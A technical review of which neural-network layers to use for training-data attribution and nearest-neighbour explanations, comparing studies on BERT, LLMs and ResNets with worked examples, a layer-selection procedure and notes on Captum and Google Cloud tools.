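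They tested influence by deleting training examples and retraining the network. For each test input, they removed the k most helpful examples and recorded how the probability of the correct class changed, then did the same with the most harmful ones. With a good method, removing the helpful examples should lower that probability a lot, and removing the harmful ones should raise it a lot. The table shows the average changes for a small convolutional network that sorts news articles into four topics.

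| Weights used | Cancellation ratio | Helpful examples removed | Harmful examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second layer | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third layer | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last layer | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The two shallow layers had less cancellation and better results. With the last layer, removing supposedly harmful examples made the predictions worse. Gradients were also more alike in deeper layers, with the average cosine between two examples' gradients rising from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. This similarity makes it harder to single out the influential examples.

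Comparing four layers of one network can't show that cancellation is the cause, because the layers differ in many other ways. An experiment on biases, the constant terms that almost every training example changes, gives more direct evidence. Biases made up only 102 of the network's 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings, but their cancellation ratio was more than six times that of the other weights. Leaving them out of the attribution strengthened the effect of removing helpful examples from −0.036 to −0.065, and of removing harmful ones from 0.011 to 0.046.

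Using word-embedding gradients instead of last-layer gradients helped most in BERT models. On a toxic-comment recognition task, removing the examples ranked most helpful by last-layer gradients lowered the probability of the correct class by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.100 for word-embedding gradients. For news topics, the figures were 0.021 and 0.166. Yeh and colleagues reported a 4- to 10-fold improvement across their BERT tests. On RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, word embeddings again did better than the last layer, but removing their top-ranked examples lowered the probability by only 0.030.

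For BERT and RoBERTa, though, they compared the word embeddings only with the last layer. The first layer beat the last, as in the paper's title, but the results don't show whether it would also beat the layers in between.

### Is it only a search for shared words?

A word's embedding has a gradient only in texts that contain the word. Little computation is therefore needed, even though BERT-base has 23 million weights in its embedding layer, but two texts get a score only if they share words. The method might thus be little more than a keyword search.

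Yeh and colleagues tested this by replacing the similarity of the last layer's activations with TF-IDF, a score for shared words similar to BM25. When helpful examples were removed, this version had more than half the effect of word-embedding gradients for toxic comments (−0.067 against −0.100), but almost no effect for MNLI, the task behind the "not" examples (−0.004 against −0.198). A single negation can reverse the correct answer in MNLI, so shared words are a poor guide there, and gradients must be adding information beyond word overlap.

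Part of the answer is that BERT adds special tokens at the start and end of every text, and the gradients of their embeddings depend on the whole text. For two sentence pairs about annoying people and boring books, which shared no other words, these tokens contributed a score of 1.15, compared with −0.05 for an unrelated pair.

In another test, the researchers considered only the 5,000 of 50,000 toxic-comment training texts that shared the fewest words with the input. Word-embedding gradients still did better than last-layer ones (−0.018 against −0.006), but the advantage disappeared when they left out the common tokens. These effects are small and appeared only when the embeddings stayed fixed during training. With trainable embeddings, removing texts that shared few words with the input made no difference, whichever method chose them.

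The sum over words shows which words link two texts. For example, one harmless training sentence containing both "lazy" and "end" counted against the correct label of two toxic comments. "Lazy" contributed −7.6 of the total of −9.2 for the first comment, and "end" contributed −3.12 of −3.45 for the second. A list of neighbours by distance would not separate these two reasons.

### The case against cancellation

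Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested more layers on larger models. They used RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B on eight language tasks. For each task, they replaced 20% of the training labels with wrong ones and trained a model. They then estimated each training example's influence on 500 validation examples, removed the 30% with the lowest scores and retrained. Scores from a good layer should identify the mislabeled examples, so removing the lowest-scoring ones should make the retrained model more accurate. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

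Cancellation hardly predicted accuracy after retraining, although word embeddings had the lowest average cancellation in the three models reported. No correlation between cancellation and accuracy was stronger than 0.4 in either direction, and most were close to zero. In Llama, the output layer had an average cancellation ratio of 3.1, almost as low as the embeddings' 2.9, yet it was the worst layer for TracIn.

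They also prove, by counterexample, a theorem about one mislabelled and one clean training example, a weight θ with modest cancellation, and a weight ω on which the two examples cancel almost completely. For some validation example, adding ω increases the gap between the two examples' influence scores.

Suppose the gradients for θ are 1 for the mislabelled example and −0.5 for the clean one, and the gradients for ω are 2 and −1.99. The cancellation ratios are then 1.5/0.5 = 3 for θ and 3.99/0.01 = 399 for ω. If a validation example has a gradient of 1 for both weights, the scores of the two training examples differ by 1.5 using θ alone and by 1.5 + 3.99 = 5.49 using both weights. Cancellation helps here because the two examples pull ω in opposite directions, which moves their scores further apart.

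With a validation gradient of −0.5 for ω, however, the gap shrinks to |1.5 − 1.995| = 0.495. Vitel and Chhabra prove only that a favourable validation example exists, and their proof assumes that the gradients for θ and ω agree in sign somewhere. They acknowledge that the opposite can also happen. The theorem therefore shows that high cancellation is not always harmful. But Yeh and colleagues had claimed only that weights with high cancellation "may not be ideal", so the weak correlations are a stronger objection than the theorem.

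### Which layers found the wrong labels?

The next table shows TracIn's results when Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores over validation examples. They divided the attention layers of each model into four equal groups. Each number is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a layer group led to higher accuracy than another option on the same task with the same seed.

| Weights used | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
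|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| First quarter | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Output layer | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

In the three larger models, the best group of layers was after the embeddings, in the first half of the network. In RoBERTa-Large, the best group depended on the method. TracIn worked best with the embeddings, the cosine of the gradients with the third quarter of the network, and DataInf, which corrects for how sharply the loss curves, with the last quarter.

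Despite the paper's title, the first layer beat the output layer in all four models. But the results contradict the stronger conclusion that the first layer is the best place to measure influence.

The comparison may also put the embeddings at a disadvantage. Vitel and Chhabra trained their models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices in each attention layer. They computed gradients for the word embeddings, which training never changed, so the embedding scores describe updates that did not take place. Yeh and colleagues trained the embeddings in most of their experiments, so the two studies measure slightly different things. Fixed embeddings can still give useful scores, as the test with few shared words showed.

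### Llama and the random baseline

For Llama, differences between layers mean little when scores are averaged, because no layer group did better than removing 30% of the training examples at random. Random removal and the best layer group, the second quarter with DataInf, both had a win rate of 0.64 against all the other options. Many of the wrongly labelled examples had high influence scores in this model, so removing the lowest-scoring examples left them in the training set.

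Vitel and Chhabra later found a combination that did beat random removal, by a statistically significant margin. It used the cosine of gradients, voting instead of averaging, and a single LoRA matrix in the eighth or ninth layer, attached to the part of attention that determines what information a token passes on. But they picked these two layers because those layers had caught the most wrong labels, which they could count only because they had added the errors themselves. A developer with an ordinary dataset would not know which layers to pick. Vitel and Chhabra suggest that the problem arose because Llama has only 16 layers, while the other models have 24 to 32, but one shallow model is not enough to tell.

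### Voting instead of averaging

Averaging can hide an example that seriously harms predictions on a few inputs. Suppose a mislabelled example has the lowest influence of five training examples on two validation inputs and the highest on a third. Its average rank is (1 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2.33. A clean example that ranks second-lowest on all three inputs has an average rank of 2, so a filter based on average ranks removes the clean example first.

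Vitel and Chhabra instead rank training examples by votes for removal. For each validation example at each layer in the group, the training example with the lowest score gets k votes, the next lowest gets k − 1, and so on down to zero. With k = 2, the mislabelled example in this case gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 votes and the clean one gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the mislabelled one is removed first. The scheme ignores validation examples that the model gets wrong.

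For TracIn on Mistral, voting changed both the results and how much the layer mattered. The win rates here are against every other combination of method, layer and scoring scheme, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Weights used | Averaging | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| First quarter | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Second quarter | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Third quarter | 0.34 | 0.73 |
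| Last quarter | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Output layer | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| All layers | 0.27 | 0.81 |

The best and worst choices are 0.32 apart with averaging but only 0.10 apart with voting, where the output layer does about as well as the embeddings. Much of the apparent weakness of deep layers on this task therefore came from averaging the scores.

The formula for the output layer suggests why. In a two-class task, a training example labelled "positive" tends to help positive inputs and hurt negative ones, whether or not its label is correct. Averaging over a balanced validation set cancels most of these effects. Voting counts only the harm, so help to other inputs cannot offset it.

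Averaging ranks instead of scores raised the output layer's win rate only from 0.27 to 0.32, so the gain from voting does not come from removing very large scores. But voting lowered most of the results for the cosine of gradients on Mistral, and on Llama and RoBERTa it reduced accuracy on some tasks, especially judging whether sentences are grammatical.

Using every layer with averaging was no better than using the output layer alone, and the two accuracies were almost the same on each task. This suggests that the output layer's large gradients dominate the sum. A developer who computes TracIn over the whole network may in effect be using only the output layer without knowing it.

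### Themes in the middle of a 52-billion-parameter model

The noise tests show which layers are useful for cleaning data, but not what the retrieved examples have in common with the input. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked at this in a model with 52 billion parameters. Their method resembles TracIn but takes account of curvature:

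influence = ∇f(x′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

f is the log-probability that the model gives to a chosen answer. If ∇f is instead the gradient of the loss on that answer, the sign is reversed so that a positive score still counts as support. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Suppose one weight contributes 5 to the dot product of the gradients and another contributes 2, but the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first. Dividing by the relative curvature changes the contributions to 0.5 and 2, so the second weight matters more. Curvature can therefore change which layers dominate. On average, influence was spread about evenly over the layers of this model, unlike in the TracIn results for Mistral.

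To make H manageable, Grosse and colleagues treat the layers as independent, which lets them compute influence for the lower, middle or upper third of the network separately. One of their queries was the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" with the answer "the Consumer Price Index". The most influential text for each third was:

- **Shallow third:** a report on the US inflation figures for July 2018, which repeatedly mentions the Consumer Price Index.
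- **Middle third:** a guide to economic indicators, including personal income, consumer confidence and house prices.
- **Deep third:** another text that shares the words of the answer.

The middle layers thus retrieved a text on the same theme, while the layers at both ends retrieved texts with the same wording. Grosse and colleagues report this as a general pattern. Middle-layer embeddings are also better at sorting texts by meaning, which fits this pattern, although embeddings and gradients won't necessarily give the same results.

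In discussing another result, the model's sensitivity to word order, they suggest that shallow layers process the words the model has already read and deep layers work out the exact words to come. If so, a training text that puts the answer before the question updates the wrong layers. This could explain why texts with English followed by a Mandarin translation influenced an English-to-Mandarin query much more than the same texts in reverse order. In one case, reversing the order lowered the score from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

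The layer comparison re-ranked only 10,000 preselected sequences, so a text that the preselection missed could not appear in any layer's results. It also left out the attention weights and used only the multilayer perceptron in each transformer layer. Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change around the final weights, which can differ from the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues did not delete the middle-layer texts to see whether the model's answer changed. A shared theme makes a text more interesting as an explanation, but it does not show that the text had more effect on the answer.

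### Choosing a layer that ignores wording

If shallow and deep gradients are more sensitive to wording, rephrasing an input should change their rankings more. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, turned this idea into a rule for choosing a layer. Their goal was to select the 5% of a large training collection that would most help a model with a particular task. They first made several versions of each example of the task, with small changes in wording or formatting but the same content. They then gave each layer l a score:

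S(l) = μ̂(l) − α σ̂(l)

The update strength μ is the average length of the weight update that an example would cause at that layer. The instability σ measures how much the update varies between versions of the same example. The hats mean that both are rescaled across layers to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The researchers set α, the penalty for instability, to 0.7.

For illustration, take three layers with these rescaled values:

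| Layer | Update strength | Instability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.20 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| Deep | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The deep layer has the strongest updates, but the rule selects the middle layer because updates there depend less on wording. On five real tasks, the rule selected layers 12 to 16 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B and 18 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

Gu and colleagues then measured how much the selected training data changed when they reworded the task examples. Like Jiang and colleagues, they scored overlap as the share of all selected examples that appeared in both selections. For LLaMA-2, the average overlap was 58.3% with their full method and 49.1% with TracIn over all layers. If two selections are the same size, these scores correspond to roughly 74% and 66% of each selection's examples also appearing in the other.

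The full method also uses a separate text-embedding model. Without it, the chosen layer's gradients reached 56.4%, so most of the gain came from the gradients. Some of that could be due to using one checkpoint instead of TracIn's four. The test also favours the rule, because the rule picks a layer for being stable under rewording and the test measures that stability. If the same rewordings were used to choose the layer and to test it, part of the gain comes from that reuse. On a question-answering task with Qwen3, however, an older method that uses all layers was clearly more stable (62.8% against 50.0%).

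Accuracy after training is a more independent check. LLaMA-2's average accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher after training on the selected data than on a random selection, compared with a gain of 0.4 points for TracIn. On one general-knowledge test, the researchers also trained LLaMA-2 on data selected using every third layer in turn. The layers with the best scores, around layer 15, were in the region with the best accuracy. Averaging the gradient similarities of the top three or five layers improved accuracy by at most 0.2 points over a single layer.

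### From gradients back to distances

Gradients and embeddings may seem to be separate ways of finding examples, but a chain of simplifications leads from one to the other. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set it out for attributions to a concept, such as flattery or malice, instead of a single answer. They represent the concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer. The product v · a(x′), where a(x′) is the layer's activation vector, measures how strongly the concept is present in a test input x′. They then ask which training examples would increase it:

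1. Start with an influence function that uses the gradient of v · a(x′) in place of the gradient of the answer.
2. Ignore the curvature H. This leaves a dot product of gradients, as in TracIn.
3. Write both gradients in terms of the chosen layer. The score becomes vᵀM∇ₐℓ(x), where ∇ₐℓ(x) is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's activations. The matrix M describes how a change of weights prompted by x would affect the activations of x′.
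4. Replace M with the identity matrix, which leaves v · ∇ₐℓ(x).
5. Replace the gradient with the difference between the activations for the training answer and for the answer the model would have given itself. (The sign also flips, because training moves against the gradient, though the paper passes over this.)
6. Drop the model's own answer, leaving v · a(x).

The last line is a dot product between v and the training example's embedding at one layer. If v were the embedding of an input instead of a concept, ranking training examples by this product would be an ordinary neighbour search.

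Each step discards information. Step 6, for example, drops the concept's strength in the model's own answer. Suppose that strength is 2.9, and the concept has a strength of 3.0 in a training answer. The example scores 0.1 after step 5 but 3.0 after step 6, even though training on it would probably change little. Kowal and colleagues call the result a first-order approximation, but the derivation does not bound the error from replacing M with the identity matrix.

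To compare the methods, they trained models on mixtures of normal and harmful data, used each method to remove the most influential examples, and retrained. The full gradient method was the most reliable. The dot product in step 6 was about 20 times faster and did well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, as with extreme opinions and malicious answers. It sometimes failed entirely when the link was indirect, as with wrong solutions to maths problems that made a model more malicious in general. But it gave the best results on a real collection of conversations. A model trained on the 5% of the data that the dot product rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, and its malice score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3.

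This method takes the concept direction from one layer and gradients from the weights of many. The activations at a layer do not depend on the weights after it, so choosing a layer for the concept also removes all deeper layers from the calculation. Kowal and colleagues followed earlier work in using layer 20 for Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 for Llama 3.1 8B, and did not compare alternatives. They did test using gradients from only every fifth or sixth layer. The resulting scores correlated above 0.9 with scores from all layers in most cases, but only at 0.6 to 0.7 for the medical and maths data.

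### Different tests favour different layers

The studies that compare layers disagree less than their titles suggest, because each counts something different as success.

| What counts as success | Model | Gradients that did best |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a few examples changes one prediction | BERT | Word embeddings, compared only with the last layer |
| Removing likely label errors raises accuracy | Mistral 7B | First half of the attention layers |
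| The top texts share the query's theme | 52-billion-parameter model | Middle third |
| Rewording the task changes the selected data little | LLaMA-2-7B | Layers 12 to 16 of 32 |

A layer can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another. Retrieving texts because they share wording is a mistake when the aim is to find texts on the same theme, but a text with the same wording may be the one that changed the prediction. A mislabelled example can slightly worsen the predictions on hundreds of inputs without being important to any one of them, so a layer that is good for finding label errors may not give good explanations.

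The best evidence that the choice of test affects which layer works best comes from within a single study. Vitel and Chhabra also gave Qwen and Mistral a task without label errors, in which training instructions of the same type as the test input, such as a particular kind of grammar exercise or maths problem, should rank first. Early layers did poorly, and layers 20 to 24, well into the second half of both networks, generally did best. For finding label errors in Mistral, the first half had been best. The datasets and training settings also differed, so the change of goal may not explain the whole shift.

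The deletion test is the most relevant of these for explaining a single prediction, but no study here has run it on the middle layers of a transformer. One likely reason is the amount of training it requires. Yeh and colleagues needed 8,000 training runs per layer for the toxic-comment test, even with a small version of BERT.

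## How should a layer be chosen in practice, and when are several better than one?

A developer should test a few candidate layers for the explanation's intended purpose, because the best layer for one purpose can be the worst for another. One layer is usually enough to justify a prediction or find duplicate images. Several are more useful for working out why a model makes mistakes or noticing that an input is unlike the training data.

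### A procedure for choosing a layer

Dong and colleagues tune the layer by hand and leave automatic selection to future work. The procedure below puts together tests from several studies.

1. Write down the question that the examples must answer. "Which training images look like this one?" and "Which training images support this label?" need different measurements. Without a question fixed in advance, it is easy to pick whichever layer returns the most appealing pictures.
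2. List the layers at the ends of blocks, and add the penultimate layer. Reading activations inside a block may be what made accuracy collapse at layer 15 of ResNet18. That network has eight blocks, so this step gives nine candidates.
3. Fix the distance, the pooling and k for all candidates. Pooling alone can replace most of the neighbours, so comparing a flattened layer with a pooled one reveals little about depth.
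4. Divide the held-out data into two sets and measure label agreement on the first. Record it separately for inputs that the network gets wrong, since two good classifiers will agree on most of the others anyway.
5. Give the network random weights and search again. If a layer still returns many of the same examples, they depend more on the images than on anything the network learned. Compare the short lists that users will see, not the rankings of the whole training set.
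6. Count hubs, since they tell users almost nothing about any one prediction.
7. Run a property-change test on whatever the question concerns, such as the background. Someone who only looks at the neighbours has to guess which shared property made them neighbours.
8. Choose the layer by the measure that fits the question. Then repeat that measure once on the second set, and report the second result.

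The last step corrects for luck in picking the layer with the highest measurement. If nine layers all have a true label agreement of 0.90 and the first set has 500 inputs, each measurement has a standard error of about 0.013, and the highest of nine independent measurements would average about 0.92. The real exaggeration would be smaller because measurements on the same images are correlated, but measuring the chosen layer again on a second set removes it.

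### Three layers and three purposes

Suppose a ResNet18 sorts photographs into cows, horses and sheep, and labels 900 of 1,000 held-out images correctly. Its developer wants to find out whether the network relies on backgrounds, show users examples that support each label, and find near-duplicates in the training set, such as cropped or recompressed copies of one photograph. For the last task, the developer makes altered copies of some training images and checks whether each copy's nearest neighbour is its original. The figures in the table are invented.

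| Measurement (invented figures) | Block 2 | Block 5 | Penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Label agreement on the network's 100 errors | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Share of ten neighbours that stay the same with random weights | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Share of places in neighbour lists taken by the most frequent 1% of examples | 6% | 9% | 5% |
| Share of the neighbours' advantage over random images lost when the background changes | 25% | 55% | 15% |
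| Altered copies whose original ranks first | 97% | 90% | 62% |

The penultimate layer is the best choice for justifying predictions. Its neighbours match the network's label on 94% of the images and on 80 of the 100 errors, while block 5's neighbours match it on only 40 of those errors. If agreement on the second set is 0.93, that is the figure to report.

Block 2 is best for finding near-duplicates. It does badly on the random-weights test, but that hardly matters here because the question is about the photographs, not the network. The penultimate layer does worst because training has placed all the cow photographs close together in that layer's representation, so a copy's original is only one of many nearby.

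A developer looking for a background shortcut should use block 5. Changing the background removes more than half of the neighbours' advantage there, so the developer has a good chance of noticing that images of cows on grass retrieve other cows on grass. Block 5 also has the most hubs, so the developer should set these repeated images aside before looking for a pattern.

Even a clear pattern at block 5 would not prove that the network uses grass to recognise cows, since later layers might discard the information about grass. The developer also needs to change the backgrounds and count how often the predicted label changes. The low figure of 15% at the penultimate layer does not rule out a serious shortcut, because although it could mean that every image lost a little of its advantage, it could also mean that 15% of the images lost all of it and moved to another class.

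### Deep k-Nearest Neighbours

Neighbours at the penultimate layer can all support a prediction while neighbours at earlier layers do not. Deep k-Nearest Neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel introduced in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, turns this kind of disagreement into a score:

1. At every layer, find the k training examples nearest to the input by cosine similarity. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75.
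2. For each possible label, count the neighbours at all layers whose own label is different.
3. Make the same count for a calibration set of held-out inputs, using their true labels. Papernot and McDaniel used 750 or 850 inputs.
4. For each possible label of the new input, find the share of calibration inputs whose count is at least as high.
5. Predict the label with the highest share. That share is the prediction's credibility.

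In symbols, the count for input x and label j is

α(x, j) = Σ_λ (number of neighbours at layer λ whose label is not j)

and the share for that label is

p_j(x) = (number of calibration inputs with a count of at least α(x, j)) / (number of calibration inputs)

A small invented case has three layers and k = 5, which makes 15 neighbours in all.

| Label | Neighbours at layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Neighbours with a different label |
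|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Dog | 2 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Truck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

Suppose the counts for ten calibration inputs are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 12. Three of them are at least 5, so "cat" has a share of 0.3. One is at least 11, so "dog" has a share of 0.1. "Truck" has a share of 0. The method predicts "cat" with a credibility of 0.3.

It also reports a confidence, which is 1 minus the second-highest share, or 0.9 here. High confidence with low credibility means that "cat" is clearly the best available label, but the training data support it less than they support most ordinary predictions. A photograph of a fox might produce this result.

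Calibration is the main difference from the conformity score that Wallace and colleagues used for text. In this case, conformity is 10/15, or 0.67. Comparing this score with those of ordinary inputs in the calibration set shows whether it is low.

Accuracy barely changed when the neighbours' prediction replaced the network's. It fell from 99.2% to 99.1% on MNIST and rose from 90.6% to 90.9% on Street View House Numbers (SVHN) and from 93.4% to 93.6% on a set of traffic signs. Papernot and McDaniel also used the scores to look for test images with high credibility for a label other than the official one, and found several digits in MNIST and SVHN whose official labels were wrong or doubtful.

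The count weights every layer equally, which suits the small networks in these experiments better than very deep ones. In ResNet152, most layers retrieve few neighbours from the input's own class, so they would add many mismatches to every input's count. The comparison would still be fair because calibration inputs would have high counts too, but the informative layers near the output would make up only a small part of the total.

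### Does the score recognise unfamiliar images?

A network must give every image one of its labels, even an image that belongs to none of its classes. Papernot and McDaniel tested the credibility score on unfamiliar images, using images from another dataset and test images rotated by 45 degrees. They compared the average credibility with the average probability the network gave to its chosen label.

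| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Average credibility | Network's average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters A to J | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

The paper's introduction summarizes this as credibility below 10%, compared with 20% to 50% for the network, but the below-10% figure is true only for MNIST.

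The two columns are also on different scales. Credibility is a rank among calibration inputs, so ordinary images get values across the whole range. When Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rebuilt the method for MNIST in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, ordinary test images had an average credibility of 66%, whereas the network's probability for ordinary images is nearly always above 80%. Both measures therefore fall a long way on unfamiliar images, but the averages do not show which one better separates unfamiliar images from ordinary ones. To find out, one would fix the share of ordinary images that each measure may wrongly reject, say 5%, and count how many unfamiliar images it catches.

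Papernot and McDaniel also hoped the method would resist adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to fool a model. Sitawarin and Wagner found that this protection is limited, and that the credibility score cannot detect such images without significantly reducing accuracy on ordinary ones.

### The basketball photograph

Papernot and McDaniel used nearest neighbours to investigate a suspected case of racial bias. Pierre Stock and Moustapha Cissé had found that a ResNet trained on ImageNet labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images showed seven black and three white basketball players. Many had a ball of similar colour in the air, often near the top of the picture.

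When they cropped the football out, the label changed to "racket". The ten neighbours were now all white tennis players, most noticeably on green lawns, and often dressed in white with a hand in the air. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that both the ball and skin colour had contributed to the first label.

The crop is the better evidence because the label changed when the input did, although cropping also changed the framing. The neighbours are harder to interpret. If about 70% of ImageNet's basketball pictures show black players, a random draw would also give about seven out of ten. The search also covered only training images from the predicted class, so a basketball prediction could retrieve only basketball pictures.

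The neighbours in the best-known illustration of Deep k-Nearest Neighbours came from the last hidden layer alone. The illustration therefore shows an ordinary search at the default layer and gives no evidence that several layers explain a prediction better than one.

### What several layers show side by side

Credibility depends on the total number of mismatched neighbours across all layers, so it hides where the layers disagree. In the cat example, three of the five mismatched neighbours were at the first layer and none at the last. The count would also be 5 if all the neighbours at the first two layers were cats and all those at the third were dogs. The network would then probably predict "dog", and it would be worth examining what changes between the second and third layers. Only a display that shows each layer separately distinguishes the two cases.

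The difference matters for deciding how to repair a model. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, a guide to a service that retrieves neighbours for customers' models, describes a classifier that labels a bird in silhouette as a plane. If the neighbours are all planes in silhouette, the guide recommends collecting more silhouettes of birds. If they are mostly birds, it suggests a more complex model, because the network had the data but failed to learn from them.

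At the penultimate layer, an image's nearest training examples nearly always belong to the predicted class. If a network mistakes a bird's silhouette for a plane, a developer who looks only at that layer will seldom see anything but planes. A developer who also looks at a middle layer might find birds there, which would suggest that the network represented the silhouette as similar to other birds before it made the error.

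The depth at which the neighbours' labels settle can also expose a shortcut. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) stacked pairs of small images one above the other and trained ResNet18 networks to tell two classes apart. During training, either half was enough to identify the class. For the test, they blanked out the top half, leaving only the bottom half to go on. They measured how hard each kind of image was by its average prediction depth.

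| Top half (prediction depth) | Bottom half (prediction depth) | Accuracy with both halves | Accuracy with the bottom half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.8% |

The networks ignored the top half when it was harder than the bottom half. When it was easier, they relied on it so completely that their accuracy fell to chance without it. Accuracy on data like the training set was above 99% in both cases, so it did not reveal which half the networks were using.

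Murali and colleagues treat a cluster of predictions that settle in early layers as suspicious, and in their experiments the cluster appeared within two passes through the training data. Predictions for clear, typical images also settle early, so the cluster alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The next step is to look at the nearest training examples at the layer where the labels settle. If they share a hospital's text marker or a patch of grass, the suspicion is much stronger.

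### Shortcuts do not sit in one layer

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, give another reason to look at more than one depth. They trained image networks on data with a misleading clue, such as a background that gave away the class of the bird pasted onto it, and tested them on images where the clue was useless. To find which blocks were responsible, they trained some blocks on the misleading data and the rest on clean data.

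For illustration, let a network trained on clean data have an error rate of 5%, and one trained on misleading data 25%. The shortcut has added 20 percentage points. Two mixed networks show how much of this is due to the early blocks:

- If the early blocks learn from misleading data and the later ones from clean data, and the error rate is 13%, then 8 of the 20 points remain. The early blocks have lost features that the later ones needed, which Tsoy and Konstantinov call forgetting.
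- If the early blocks learn from clean data and the later ones from misleading data, and the error rate is 19%, then clean early blocks have removed 6 of the 20 points. Those 6 points measure how far the early blocks had encoded the misleading clue.

Tsoy and Konstantinov tested four architectures, each divided into six blocks, and found that no single block accounted for the whole effect. Shallow blocks contributed mostly by encoding the clue, and deep blocks by losing the useful features. A shallow or middle layer may therefore be the best place to see that neighbours share a background, while a deep layer may show that they share little else. This is an inference, because the tests measured error rates, not neighbours. The pattern varied a lot between datasets and architectures, so a block that exposes a shortcut in one network may not expose it in another.

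### Which layers to put side by side

Adjacent layers often return nearly the same examples, so showing examples from both wastes space. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose several layers that complement each other. Using a sample of labelled data, the method first picks the layer from which a linear model best predicts the labels. For each remaining layer, it removes the information already in the chosen layers and measures how well the rest predicts the part of the labels that is still unexplained. It also favours layers whose embeddings vary evenly in many directions, and penalises those that resemble a layer already chosen.

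Batra and colleagues report that the final layer alone is rarely the best basis for a new task. However, their aim was accuracy, and two layers that complement each other in a linear model may still have similar neighbours. Neighbourhood overlap is a more direct guide for explanations. A developer could start with the penultimate layer and, from the candidates that have passed the tests for random weights and hubs, add the one that shares the fewest neighbours with it. Without those tests, a layer with meaningless neighbours would be chosen, because it shares almost none with any other layer.

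### What current tools let users choose

Captum, an open-source library for explaining PyTorch models, has a function that takes the names of one or more layers and returns a separate list of neighbours for each (Captum, *Influential Examples*). Google's service instead uses one embedding per model (Google Cloud, *Configure example-based explanations*).

| | Captum | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | One or several | One named output, or a model that outputs embeddings |
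| Default distance | Cosine similarity | Dot product, without normalisation |
| Search | Exact | Approximate or exact |
| Advice on the layer | None | Penultimate is common, but try a few |

Google Cloud suggests comparing a few layers by how often the retrieved examples share the input's class or by whether they look sensible. However, class match favours the deepest layers, and a layer may return sensible-looking examples that it would also return with random weights.

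The default in Google's full search settings favours training examples with long embeddings, and Google Cloud recommends normalising the vectors to rank by cosine similarity. Users can also restrict the results to certain labels. This helps them compare the predicted class with the runner-up, but allowing only the predicted class hides disagreement.

By default, Captum returns the training examples with the highest scores. This is right for cosine similarity, but the Euclidean function in its source code gives higher scores to examples that are further apart. A user who switches to that function without reversing the search direction will get the least similar training examples.

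Captum's version of TracIn uses gradients from all layers unless the user selects specific ones, and Captum's *TracInCP Tutorial* warns that selecting many layers slows it down. A faster version uses only the last fully connected layer, but gradients from that layer did poorly in most tests on language models.

Google's service is a poor basis for a new project. Google Cloud stopped adding features to it on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. The suggested replacements, SHAP and LIME, attribute predictions to input features and do not retrieve training examples.

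### Storage, search time and attention

The cost of a layer depends mainly on how one turns its activations into a vector. In a ResNet18 that reads images of 224 by 224 pixels, the first blocks output 64 grids of 56 by 56 numbers. With 50,000 training images and four bytes per number, the cost of storing embeddings is as follows:

| What is stored | Numbers per image | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First block, flattened | 200,704 | 40 GB |
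| First block, averaged over each grid | 64 | 13 MB |
| All eight blocks, flattened | 752,640 | 151 GB |
| All eight blocks, averaged over each grid | 1,920 | 384 MB |

Captum saves the full activations of each chosen layer to disk, and its built-in distance functions flatten them. A user can write a function that averages each grid first, but this speeds up the comparison without reducing storage.

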